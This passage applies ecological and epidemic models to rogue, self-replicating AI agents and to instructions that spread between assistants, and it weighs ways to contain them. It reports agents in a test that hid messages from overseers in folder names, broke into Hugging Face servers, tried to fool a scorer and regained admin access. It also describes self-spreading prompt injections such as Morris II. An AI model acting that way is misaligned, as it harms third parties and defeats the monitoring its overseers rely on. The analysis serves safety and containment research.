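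Prices limit the agent as well. Unlike spores in a pond, an agent that rents a server competes with paying customers and has to pay what they pay. If computing power becomes scarce and the price rises, the agents that earn little will be the first unable to afford it. Boudry expected feral AI to face competition from benign AI, and this is one way it could happen. Higher prices give no protection against agents that steal their computing power, and little against agents that earn a good income.

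In other ways, computing power makes containment harder than a pond does. A tolerant frog gains nothing from the fungus it carries, but a hosting company earns money from an agent that pays. If one company turns the agent away, a rival can take the business, and the harm continues. Each company bears the cost of being strict, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Laws that bind all the sellers could change this, but only where governments can enforce them.

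Harmful agents share their supply of computing power with everyone else. The same data centre may host a hospital's records and a scam agent, so cutting off the whole supply would do more damage than most agents could. To cut off only the harmful agents, people must be able to tell them from legitimate ones. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that this will become very hard as more people run their own semi-autonomous agents.

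Finally, the reservoir grows as companies add computing power to meet legitimate demand, so the room for harmful agents could expand even while defenders are removing them. The formula for extinction, however, assumes that the infection rate from the reservoir is constant.

### How far the supply depends on people

People supply the electricity, cooling, network connections and spare parts that computers need, and they make the chips through supply chains that cross many countries. An agent that destroyed the economy would therefore eventually lose the machines it runs on. To this extent, people are part of its host, and Boudry's rule might apply.

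But the harm would have to be enormous before this feedback began. In GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the total damage from worms in 2026. Their median estimates rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed that AI had made elite hacking ability widely available. The figures come from a pilot survey in 2025, before the strongest hacking models existed, and they cover worms that people launch. Even so, $50 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output. A loss of that size would ruin many businesses but barely affect the supply of computing power.

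The feedback also protects some people much more than others. An agent depends on power-station workers, chip makers and network engineers, and on the people who feed and supply them. But it could severely harm a pensioner whose savings it steals, or a country with few data centres, without reducing its supply of computing power.

Natural selection among agents would probably not produce restraint either. Like Boldin and Kisdi's parasite that lowers its host's birth rate, an agent that spreads faster by damaging the economy gets the full benefit but shares the eventual loss of computing power with every other agent.

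Unlike a virus, a capable agent might foresee that it would lose its computing power if the people who maintain it died. It could respond by sparing those people or by trying to replace them with machines. If robots could run power stations, data centres and chip factories without human help, the agent would no longer depend on people, and this reason to expect them to survive would disappear.

For now, this dependence is a serious objection to any scenario in which agents exterminate humanity and keep running. It is a weaker objection to human extinction, because an agent does not have to outlast its victims to kill them. In the single-host model, a severe first epidemic could wipe out the herd before the shortage of hosts stopped the parasite. Data centres could likewise keep running for some time after the damage that would eventually shut them down, as fungus persists in a cave after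 the bats have gone. An agent that caused a catastrophe by other means, such as a biological weapon, might do all its harm in that time.

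## Whether a population of AI agents can be pushed below the size it needs

In the single-host model, a parasite declines once too few hosts are left. A population of cooperating AI agents might also decline once too few agents are left, no matter how many computers are still vulnerable. Defenders would then only have to remove enough agents for the rest to dwindle on their own, rather than find every copy.

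Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, worked out how such a minimum could arise. They started from Allee and Bowen's 1932 finding that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. If members of a species depend on one another strongly enough, the species has what *The spread of non‐native species* calls an Allee threshold, a density below which the population shrinks even in a good habitat. Such thresholds usually worry conservationists, but one in a harmful replicator would work against it.

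### Agents that work alone

Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as a member of the population only if it is running and can help add members, so a copied file that nobody runs does not count. An agent that controls several helpers counts once. New members can be fresh copies, freely available models started on hijacked computers, or existing AI systems that the group recruits. The population loses members when their money or stolen credentials run out, or when someone shuts them down.

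Suppose that N agents work separately. In each interval, every agent makes one attempt to add others, which succeeds with probability q. A success adds c agents on average, and a share m of the existing agents drops out. Then:

Change in number of agents per interval = N(cq − m)

The population grows if q is above m/c, and shrinks until it dies out if q is below. If each success adds one agent and 20 per cent of agents drop out per interval, each agent has to succeed at least one time in five to keep the population from shrinking. This threshold is the same for a population of any size, because 1,000 agents gain and lose 1,000 times as many members as one agent does. Defenders therefore have no critical size to push the population below, and a single survivor can rebuild it if q is above m/c.

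### How pooling work creates a critical size

Now suppose that the agents make one joint attempt per interval and share what they find. The attempt succeeds with probability P(N), which depends on the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a success lets every member add c agents, as if the whole group had got through one locked door and each member could then start copies on the other side. The equation becomes:

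Change in number of agents per interval = N[cP(N) − m]

To work out P(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, most of which lead nowhere. They assume that searching one level deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth. But every level also multiplies the number of branches, so depth rises only with the logarithm of the work done. If the work grows in proportion to the number of agents, the result is:

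P(N) = 1 − (1 − P0)(N/N0)^(−g)

Here P0 is the success rate of a group of N0 agents, and g is the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the group multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 2^(−g). The population breaks even when P(N) equals m/c, which gives:

Critical population size = N0 × [(1 − P0)/(1 − m/c)]^(1/g)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the break-even rate is 20 per cent and g is 0.035. Each doubling of the group removes about 2.4 per cent of the remaining failures, so the group needs nearly five doublings to break even. The critical size is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The table shows what happens at other sizes if a success adds one agent per member and 20 per cent of members drop out per interval.

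| Agents | Success rate of a joint attempt | Average change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −1.6 |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4 |
| 167 | 17.1% | −4.9 |
| 400 | 19.6% | −1.6 |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +21 |

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see their number fall and might conclude that the model was safe in any quantity. Crawley and Tanaka's main warning is against drawing that conclusion. A population above the critical size does grow, but slowly at first. A population of 1,000 gains only about 2 per cent per interval.

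Because the collaboration gain in the example is small, the critical size is extremely sensitive to the other figures. If 16 agents succeeded 12 per cent of the time instead of 10, the critical size would fall to about 244. If 22 per cent of agents dropped out per interval instead of 20, it would rise to about 950. Small improvements in defence could therefore create a large safety margin, and a slightly better model could eliminate it. For the same reason, nobody could calculate the critical size reliably from rough measurements.

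### What a threshold would offer defenders

The threshold that Crawley and Tanaka present as a danger would also help with containment. Suppose the population has reached 1,000 agents. If defenders remove 500, the population slowly grows back, but if they remove 600, the remaining 400 are too few and dwindle without further removals. Biologists have studied thresholds as a way to contain gene-edited species for much the same reason.

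Cutting well below the threshold would be wise, because a population just under it shrinks very slowly. With these figures, 400 agents would take about 110 intervals to shrink to 16, while 200 would take about 48. In the meantime, the agents might get better at their work, and a rise in P0 from 10 to 12 per cent would be enough to make the population of 400 grow again.

Defenders could also disrupt the agents' cooperation. *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions* (Tobin, Berec and Liebhold, 2011) describes ways to control invasive species by strengthening an Allee effect or creating one. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to cut their communications. If 1,000 agents were split into five groups of 200 that could not share discoveries, every group would be below the critical size, even though defenders had not removed any agents.

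*Density-dependence and within-host competition in a semelparous parasite of leaf-cutting ants* reports experiments in which low doses of a fungus killed no more ants than a harmless control solution did. This suggests that an infection needs a minimum number of spores to take hold.

But thresholds have not always helped pest controllers much. Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, simulated the last six to 12 stoats on an island in New Zealand, where conservationists have been trying to eradicate them since 2008. Decoys scented with pheromones distracted the simulated stoats from finding mates, but this improved the chance of eradication only modestly, and the threshold appeared only when stoats were already very rare. The simulation also assumed that no new stoats reached the island, although new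 arrivals are a continuing risk on the real island.

### Adding a steady outside supply

Crawley and Tanaka's population likewise grows only through its own efforts. The following calculation extends their model, using the figures from their example, to a case they do not consider, in which outsiders keep adding agents. People might go on launching new ones, for instance. If s agents join per interval:

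Change in number of agents per interval = N[cP(N) − m] + s

Without newcomers, a population below the critical size of 463 agents loses more agents than it adds. This shortfall peaks at 4.9 agents per interval when the population is about 167, because smaller populations have fewer agents to lose and larger ones are closer to breaking even. If more than 4.9 newcomers arrive per interval, they outweigh the shortfall at every size, and the population grows past 463 from any starting point. Removing agents then only delays the growth unless defenders keep removing them.

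A weaker supply also makes containment harder. With two newcomers per interval, the population settles at about 22 agents instead of dying out, and it takes off if it ever exceeds 385. With four, it settles at about 77 and takes off above 278. Defenders can still shrink such a population, but they have to shrink it further, and they cannot eliminate it without stopping the supply.

The population would take a long time to cross the threshold if the supply were only just large enough. At six newcomers per interval, a group of 16 would need about 220 intervals to reach 463. About 1,300 agents would have joined by then, and most of them would have dropped out. If defenders found and closed the source before the population reached 463, it would shrink again.

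The supply needed depends on the collaboration gain, which Crawley and Tanaka estimated at 0.025 to 0.069 from one set of cybersecurity tests. With the other figures unchanged, a gain of 0.025 gives a critical size of about 1,780, and a supply of about 13 agents per interval is enough to overcome the threshold. A gain of 0.069 gives a critical size of about 88 and a required supply of about two. In both cases the required supply is only about 1 or 2 per cent of the critical size, so a threshold is poor protection against a steady source of recruits.

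Chan, Kent and Johnson (2017), in *Management of invasive Allee species*, also found that a species with an Allee threshold invaded more easily in a model of two connected habitats when a larger share of its members moved between them. But with AI agents, newcomers help the population over the threshold only if they join its shared work. Five unrelated scam agents arriving each day would be a nuisance, but they would not make the existing group more capable.

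### When computers run out or large groups attract attention

In the epidemic models, parasites need no minimum population. One infected animal can start an epidemic if R0 is above 1, whether transmission is density-dependent or frequency-dependent. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses a model of this kind for attacks that spread between AI agents. Each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and infects between 2 and 4.2 of them, depending on the AI model it runs on. One infected agent can therefore start an epidemic, and the predicted share of infected agents does not depend on the network's size.

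The equivalent of R0 in Crawley and Tanaka's model is cP(N)/m, the average number of agents that each member adds before it drops out. In the example, this is 0.5 in a group of 16 and 1.1 in a group of 1,000. *Backward bifurcations and strong Allee effects in matrix models* shows that populations with a strong Allee effect can persist even if R0 is below 1, as long as they stay dense enough. So a value below 1 in a small test is much less reassuring about cooperating agents than about a virus.

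Crawley and Tanaka assume that agents never run short of computers to take over, so the population has no upper limit. They say that c should depend on N if resources become scarce. Suppose that c falls in a straight line from one to zero as the agents fill the available computers. If there is room for 20,000 agents, the critical size rises from 463 to about 570, and growth stops at about 4,800. If there is room for only 10,000, the population shrinks at every size. The effect is this strong because, in this example, the group has to become much larger for collaboration to raise its success rate slightly, and by then the shortage of computers has cancelled the improvement. Patching that reduced the room from 20,000 to 10,000 would therefore drive a population of 4,800 to extinction.

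The model also assumes that an agent is equally likely to drop out whatever the size of the population, but large populations might be easier to detect. If the share of agents that drops out per interval rises by one percentage point for every 500 agents, the population grows only when it has between about 860 and 1,990 agents. If the share rises by one point for every 400 agents, the population doesn't grow at any size.

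But defenders might also be overwhelmed. Suppose they can remove at most 50 agents per interval, and each agent, working alone, adds 0.1 agents per interval. They can then eliminate a population of fewer than 500 agents, but a larger one will keep growing, so there is a critical size even though the agents don't collaborate.

The result depends most on the assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. Suppose instead that each success opens one data centre with room for 100 agents, however many agents took part. A group of 16 would add ten agents per interval on average and lose about three, so it would grow immediately. It would stop growing at about 73 agents, when losses caught up with additions. There would be no critical size to push it below, and no takeoff. Crawley and Tanaka's assumption is plausible for a flaw that every agent can exploit separately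 once the group has found it, but much less so for a single stolen account with a spending limit.

### Searching for the last vulnerable machines

How soon a shortage of vulnerable machines slows the agents' spread depends on how they find those machines. A worm that tries addresses at random finds half as many vulnerable machines when half as many remain, so its spread is density-dependent. An agent that searches deliberately can keep its contact rate up for much longer, as Tasmanian devils keep finding mates when devils are rare.

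Suppose an agent needs ten hours to break into a machine but only one minute to find one when 10,000 vulnerable machines remain. If search time rises in proportion as machines become rarer, finding one takes 100 minutes when 100 remain. The agent then breaks into machines only 14 per cent more slowly, although 99 per cent of its targets are gone. Its rate falls sharply only near the end, and is 62 per cent below its initial level when ten machines are left. Until then, transmission looks almost frequency-dependent.

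The worm that Guan and colleagues released into a network of 33 machines took over machines at a roughly constant rate at first, then more slowly as the network filled up and most of the remaining machines were difficult to take over. Even the initial growth was slower than Crawley and Tanaka's equation would predict, because a population grows exponentially when each member keeps adding others at a constant rate. The most likely reason is that the network was so small that copies soon had to compete for the same machines.

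Copies of the worm also retried machines that had resisted earlier attacks, each using new reasoning. If a machine withstands nine attempts in ten, 20 independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of breaking in at least once. Retrying therefore lets a large population break into machines that a small one probably never would. But it does not create a critical size, because 20 copies make 20 times as many attempts as one, and the average gain per copy stays the same.

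Patching reduces the number of vulnerable machines and can make the rest take longer to attack. In the example with the ten-hour attack, doubling the attack time would nearly halve the contact rate, a much larger effect than removing 99 per cent of the targets would have. Removing targets is still worthwhile because it limits how many machines the agents can ever hold. But patches have to arrive quickly. Guan and colleagues' worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with flaws that had become public only in April or May 2026.

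### What tests show about larger groups

Crawley and Tanaka write that their model does not establish whether any current population of agents is near a threshold. To find out, researchers would have to measure how a group's chance of adding new agents changes with its size, but the available evidence comes from other tasks.

The most relevant test is SEC-Bench Pro, in which agents must produce a working attack on a known software flaw. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a score of 71.2 per cent for one agent and 74.3 per cent for a group of four. OpenAI also tested groups of 16, and Crawley and Tanaka used all three group sizes to estimate the gains of 0.025 to 0.069. The gains were higher on a test of difficult web searches, at 0.113 to 0.328. Crawley and Tanaka use these estimates only to check that the model is not obviously wrong, since many other curves would fit three points equally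 well and predict very different results for hundreds of agents.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups on a different kind of work. The agents had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, with no central coordinator. Across five programs, the rebuilt software passed 19 per cent of tests with one agent and 29 per cent with 128. For one of the programs, a document converter, the pass rate rose from 34 per cent with one agent to 51 per cent with 128 and 55 per cent with 1,024. If the pass rate is treated as a success rate, the collaboration gain for the converter was about 0.061 from one to 128 agents and 0.042 from 128 to 1,024. A shrinking gain would make the true critical size larger than small tests suggest, though a single program is weak evidence.

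Larger groups also worked faster. On the converter, Zhan and colleagues found that 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests after half an hour, while eight agents needed an hour and a half. Speed matters because m is the share of agents that drop out during one attempt. If the agents in Crawley and Tanaka's example took half as long over each attempt while defenders removed them at the same daily rate, m would fall to 0.10 and the group of 16 would break even.

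Other experiments suggest that adding agents can be useless or harmful. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups that had the same total computing power. The effect of using a group ranged from an 81 per cent improvement on an easily divided financial task to a 70 per cent decline on a planning task whose steps depended on one another. Groups tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Breaking into a machine and setting up a copy is a chain of dependent steps, which should limit the benefit of adding agents, but agents can easily divide up the search for a way in. The comparison also somewhat understates that benefit for a spreading population, because new agents often bring new computing power.

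In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group of OpenAI's o3-mini agents from 10 to 20 raised the number of completed tasks from 103 to 187. For the more advanced o3, the number rose from 34 to 73. Output per agent therefore hardly changed, from 10.3 to 9.4 tasks for o3-mini and from 3.4 to 3.7 for o3. If adding agents worked like this, there would be no critical size, because each agent would contribute about as much in a small group as in a large one. Both models are old, and newer ones may cooperate better.

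Crawley and Tanaka want AI companies to test progressively larger groups of agents in isolated environments, estimate the critical size for each new model, and deploy fewer agents than that. Companies are a long way from doing this. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. Large tests are expensive, and a test close to the critical size would be dangerous if the isolation failed.

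Some proposals don't depend on finding the threshold. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derived three general risk indicators from ecological models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, responded to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry by calling for fixed limits, including a ban on agents obtaining cloud computing by themselves and a requirement that people be able to revoke every agent. In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, the ban would lower c and revocation would raise m. Either change makes growth harder for a population of any size, whether or not its members cooperate.

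## Dogs, livestock and obedient AI systems as hosts

Domestic animals can maintain a disease that destroys their wild relatives. People feed domestic animals, move them around and replace those that die, so the animals often far outnumber nearby wild species and stay numerous when those species decline. How often such a reservoir infects wild animals depends largely on how people manage it. Obedient AI systems are also numerous, and people pay to keep them running. If harmful instructions can pass from one system to another, these systems could become a reservoir too.

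### Domestic dogs and African wild dogs

Rabies and canine distemper have been linked to population crashes and local extinctions of the African wild dog, an endangered pack hunter. Domestic dogs are usually the suspected source. Woodroffe, Prager and colleagues (2012), in *Contact with Domestic Dogs Increases Pathogen Exposure in Endangered African Wild Dogs*, tested this in northern Kenya, where wild dogs had disappeared in the 1980s and returned in the late 1990s. People there keep dogs to guard homes and livestock. Community land had about 3.4 domestic dogs per square kilometre, roughly 100 times the wild dogs' peak density during the study.

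Between 2001 and 2009 the team took blood from 90 wild dogs and 184 domestic dogs to test for antibodies to six pathogens. Antibodies suggest that an animal has been exposed to a pathogen and survived. For 57 of the wild dogs, the team also used radio tracking to estimate how many domestic dogs lived in the places each animal had visited over the previous year.

| Pathogen | Wild dogs with antibodies | Domestic dogs with antibodies | Odds of exposure in wild dogs when contact with domestic dogs doubles |
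|---|---|---|---|
| Rabies virus | 15% | 29% | 2.0 times as high (not statistically significant) |
| Canine distemper virus | 16% | 48% | No link found |
| Canine parvovirus | 25% | 64% | 8.7 times as high |
| Canine coronavirus | 25% | 15% | No link found |
| *Ehrlichia canis* (a bacterium) | 80% | 86% | 3.4 times as high |
| *Neospora caninum* (a single-celled parasite) | 52% | 18% | 8.5 times as high |

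The rabies result is only suggestive, since the data fit anything from a slight fall in the odds to a fourfold rise. Rabies kills most dogs that develop the disease, so blood samples from living animals miss most cases. The way the two species live is better evidence. Wild dogs in the area form packs of about nine adults and yearlings, each with a territory of some 280 square kilometres, and packs seldom meet. Rabies can spread through a pack and then die out for lack of new hosts. Domestic dogs live close enough together to keep it circulating, and Woodroffe and colleagues concluded that domestic dogs are probably the reservoir for rabies in this area.

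With distemper, however, wild dogs that came near more domestic dogs were no more likely to have been exposed to the virus, even though most domestic dogs with distemper antibodies lived among people. Exposure among wild dogs peaked in 2003, which looks like a passing outbreak. Other wild animals may maintain the virus, in which case treating domestic dogs would do little to protect wild dogs.

For the remaining pathogens, a link with domestic dogs does not prove that the pathogens need those dogs to persist. Parvovirus survives in the environment, *Ehrlichia* lives in ticks, and *Neospora* passes from mother to pup and is more common in wild dogs than in domestic ones. Contact with domestic dogs may only add to infections that would persist anyway. Wild dogs in large reserves far from any domestic dogs have been exposed to all six pathogens.

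The Kenyan population's density rose nearly fourfold during the study, so infection from all sources was evidently not enough to drive it extinct. Woodroffe and colleagues suggest that regular exposure may even help the population by maintaining some immunity, but they warn that much more contact with domestic dogs could reverse the growth.

### Pneumonia in bighorn sheep

Domestic sheep commonly carry *Mycoplasma ovipneumoniae*, a bacterium that does them little harm. In the bighorn sheep of western North America, it can set off pneumonia that kills much of a herd. In early experiments, nearly all the bighorns penned with ordinary domestic sheep died. Besser and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with four domestic sheep that did not carry the bacterium, and three of the four bighorns stayed healthy for more than 100 days. The sample was very small, and other bacteria contribute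 to the pneumonia, but the result was strikingly different from those of the earlier experiments.

Unlike wild dogs with rabies, bighorns can sustain this infection themselves. Some ewes survive as carriers and infect lambs, which may die in large numbers for years afterwards. A single contact with a stray domestic sheep can therefore start a lasting problem, and keeping domestic sheep away afterwards does not end it. If a target population can sustain an infection itself, one contact with a reservoir can do permanent damage.

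### Instructions that spread between AI systems

As a defence, Boudry proposes using docile, domesticated AI to hunt down feral AI. Docile systems follow instructions, but a language model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from ones that someone else has put in the text it is reading. For example, an assistant that reads its owner's email and drafts replies will sometimes follow an instruction in a stranger's message. If the instruction also gets the assistant to repeat it in messages that other assistants read, it is a replicator.

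A spreading instruction uses AI systems that are already running at their owners' expense, so it spreads without copying model weights or starting new agents. An agent that copies its own files to a server, by contrast, has to find a way to pay for the server. *Personality Self-Replicators* also describes what it calls parasitic AI patterns, such as chatbot personas that people find compelling and pass on to one another. Those patterns spread only as long as people choose to copy them, whereas a spreading instruction can move between systems without their owners' involvement.

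The basic reproduction number of a text that spreads between obedient AI systems is the number of systems that read each infected system's output, multiplied by the chance that a reader obeys and passes the text on. If an infected assistant's messages reach 20 other assistants before someone cleans it up, the text spreads when more than one reader in 20 obeys.

Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. Even if he is right, that would not stop the model from spreading a harmful replicator, because a host can spread something without benefiting from it, as a dog does with rabies.

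In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested a self-spreading prompt on email assistants. They called it Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. It arrived in an email, made the assistant reveal personal information and copied itself into the assistant's replies. The AI models in that test are now out of date, but newer ones can be vulnerable too. In the *AgentWorm* model, an infected agent passes the attack to 40 to 84 per cent of the agents it contacts.

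### What happened on OpenClaw and Moltbook

Many people began using assistants of this kind in early 2026 through OpenClaw, a free program for running long-lived agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* quotes a safety audit of 34 test cases, in which OpenClaw was generally reliable but tended to fail when requests were vague, goals were open-ended or a prompt designed to get round its safeguards looked harmless. The essay also mentions ClawHavoc, a real attack that exploited "skills", the add-on instructions that users share.

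Moltbook, a forum only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 27,269 agents and 345,000 comments in nine days. Agents seemed to found a religion, publish manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. To many observers, ideas seemed to be spreading between machines without human help.

People had staged much of the activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to work out which agents were acting without human prompting. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, while one that a person tells to post will do so at irregular times. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent had regular timing, 55 per cent had very irregular timing and the rest fell in between. None of the six episodes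 that went viral began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement, because a failing server could also cause it. Promotional language and other supposed signs were no more common among irregular accounts. But Li found better support in a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. About 88 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, as one would expect if their owners were paying close attention. There is plenty of other evidence of staging. A security firm found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and a flaw let anyone post as any agent. At one stage, four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments.

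Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents start movements of their own. It is better evidence about whether they could carry someone else's text, since a person can write an instruction that then spreads without further help. Researchers cited by Li found hidden or hostile instructions in 2.6 per cent of the forum's content. At that rate, an agent that read 40 random posts would come across about one such instruction.

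An AI agent can read an instruction without obeying it. Zenity Labs, a security firm, wrote posts designed to make agents open a harmless link, which recorded their visits. The firm found this much harder than it had expected, because the forum limited posting, blocked duplicates and was full of noise. It deliberately went no further than the link, so it did not test whether agents would pass the instruction on.

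Other features of Moltbook would have slowed a spreading text. More than 93 per cent of comments received no reply. A text that relied on agents to paraphrase it would soon disappear, because Li also found that a post's distinctive features faded quickly as agents replied to one another. In threads that people had apparently started, only about 30 per cent of the original signal was left after one reply and 9 per cent after two. In threads started by agents that seemed autonomous, the figures were 38 and 15 per cent.

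Exact copies do not fade in this way, and about a third of all messages on Moltbook duplicated popular templates. Agents also saw posts mainly through a shared feed, so one post could reach many of them without a long chain of replies. A forum like this could therefore spread an instruction more like a contaminated pond, which infects many animals directly, than like a series of bites that pass an infection from one animal to the next. But no one seems to have recorded a harmful instruction that sustained itself there, and by March the forum had lost nearly all its momentum.

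### The message board inside OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. But they shared an internal store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave one another messages in its folder names.

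Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The board began when one agent asked for help with a task it had decided was impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it.

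Many of these agents did have impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret strings without attacking anything. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject strings obtained this way, so they looked for a way to fool it.

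On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack and look for information about the scorer. About 700 agents eventually took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been using the board for at least four hours.

It is hard to say whether the board infected these agents or only helped them do what they already wanted. Some clearly acted on other agents' requests. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents sometimes persuaded others to run experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own chance of passing, and several volunteers crashed. Wijk and colleagues think agents may have treated their peers' requests as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool,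 and says messages between agents caused them to deviate from their goals.

But most agents also had their own reasons to join. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Nobody had time to check these classifications closely. They suggest that the attack spread so easily because it appealed to agents with the same problem, not only because the agents were obedient. A message offering nothing useful might have spread much less.

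Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. In 3 to 6 of roughly 1,300 records, an agent considered alerting people, but none did. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part, but its refusal didn't protect the others, because they could still read the board.

These agents count as domesticated under Boudry's own test, since people decided how many to launch and which models to train. The agents did not start copies of themselves, but Crawley and Tanaka cite the incident as an example of a population growing by recruiting AI systems that are already running. OpenAI supplied those systems, and activity on the board fell sharply once a large share of them stopped running on 12 July.

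### How much control owners have

A company can read its agents' messages and reasoning, retrain a model, or shut down every copy, while herders have no such power over a village's dogs. After linking its agents to the attack on 20 July, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the main model's family and locked away the weights. Six days later, it found one more version still in use.

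OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an improvised message board, but the person on call advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. The package store failed in early July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to communicate. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

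Erasing the messages did not work because the habit was partly in the model. OpenAI found that its models had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training had then rewarded them for it. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. Companies select strongly for safe behaviour, but a model learns from what earns a reward in practice, so selection that people controlled throughout still favoured a trait they did not want.

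The messages and tools also outlasted the agents that made them, much as the bat fungus survives on cave walls between hosts. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues mention a later wave of agents that rediscovered the message board and adopted its method of signing messages.

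OpenAI argues that its commercial products would have behaved better. The tests ran without many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In preliminary experiments, the normal instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran those experiments itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. Owners who run open-weight models can also leave such safeguards out.

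All these agents belonged to one company, so this is close to the easiest case for control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one organisation from shared platforms, where several organisations agree on rules, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. Once agents from different organisations interact, no single owner can inspect or withdraw all of them. On Moltbook, stopping every agent would have required either the platform or about 17,000 owners to act.

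### Many copies of a few models

Animals in an inbred herd tend to be vulnerable to the same diseases, and copies of an AI model are more alike than the animals in any herd. A text that gets past the training of one copy will often get past the others. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a single model. That doesn't prove the model was unusually susceptible, because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model.

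The similarity seemed to help the agents work together. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that looked too terse for anyone to follow, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same model working on similar problems. Different agents also came up with the same ideas independently, including message boards and personal mailboxes. They also shared mistakes. Hundreds of agents worked to deceive a scorer when they could have just submitted their answers, because the scorer would never have checked how they got them.

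Running agents on a mixture of models could slow a spreading instruction. Suppose that each infected agent contacts five others before someone cleans it up, and that the instruction works on only one model. If it infects 84 per cent of the agents it reaches on that model, the highest rate in *AgentWorm*, it dies out when fewer than about 24 per cent of all agents run on that model. At the lowest rate, 40 per cent, it dies out when fewer than half do. If every agent runs on that model, the instruction spreads at either rate.

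This protection disappears if one text works on several models. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, used the same message board as agents running on the internal model and reproduced one of their attack methods. Both models came from the same company, and models from different companies might have less in common.

A uniform population is more vulnerable to a new attack, but its owners may be able to repair it faster. A vet has to treat animals one at a time, but a company can fix a model once and replace every copy it runs. Researchers who study a weakness in one copy also learn about millions of others. Copies that people have downloaded and run themselves get the fix only if those people install it.

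### When a defender is a barrier and when it is a host

The dogs in the Kenyan study protect livestock from predators, but they can also carry rabies. A defensive AI system could likewise hunt feral AI and also carry it, because it has to read what feral agents write and may need access to many machines to remove them.

Suppose that a defender cleans a compromised system with probability h each time it inspects one. With probability f, the text on that system takes over the defender, which then passes the text on to m healthy systems. Inspections reduce the number of compromised systems, on average, only if:

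f < h/m

If a defender cleans 90 per cent of the systems it inspects and could infect ten others once compromised, it does more good than harm as long as fewer than 9 per cent of inspections compromise it. If it could infect 200, the limit falls to 0.45 per cent, or about one inspection in 220. A defender with more access must therefore be harder to manipulate. Passing ordinary tests may not show how well it resists an attacker, who can keep trying different texts until one works.

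The safest defenders can pass on very little. A model that reads a proposed action and can only allow or block it may make a mistake, but it cannot send the harmful text to other systems. It resembles a person with rabies, who almost never infects anyone else. OpenAI offers a reviewing model of roughly this kind, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them and either blocks them or asks the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records tested.

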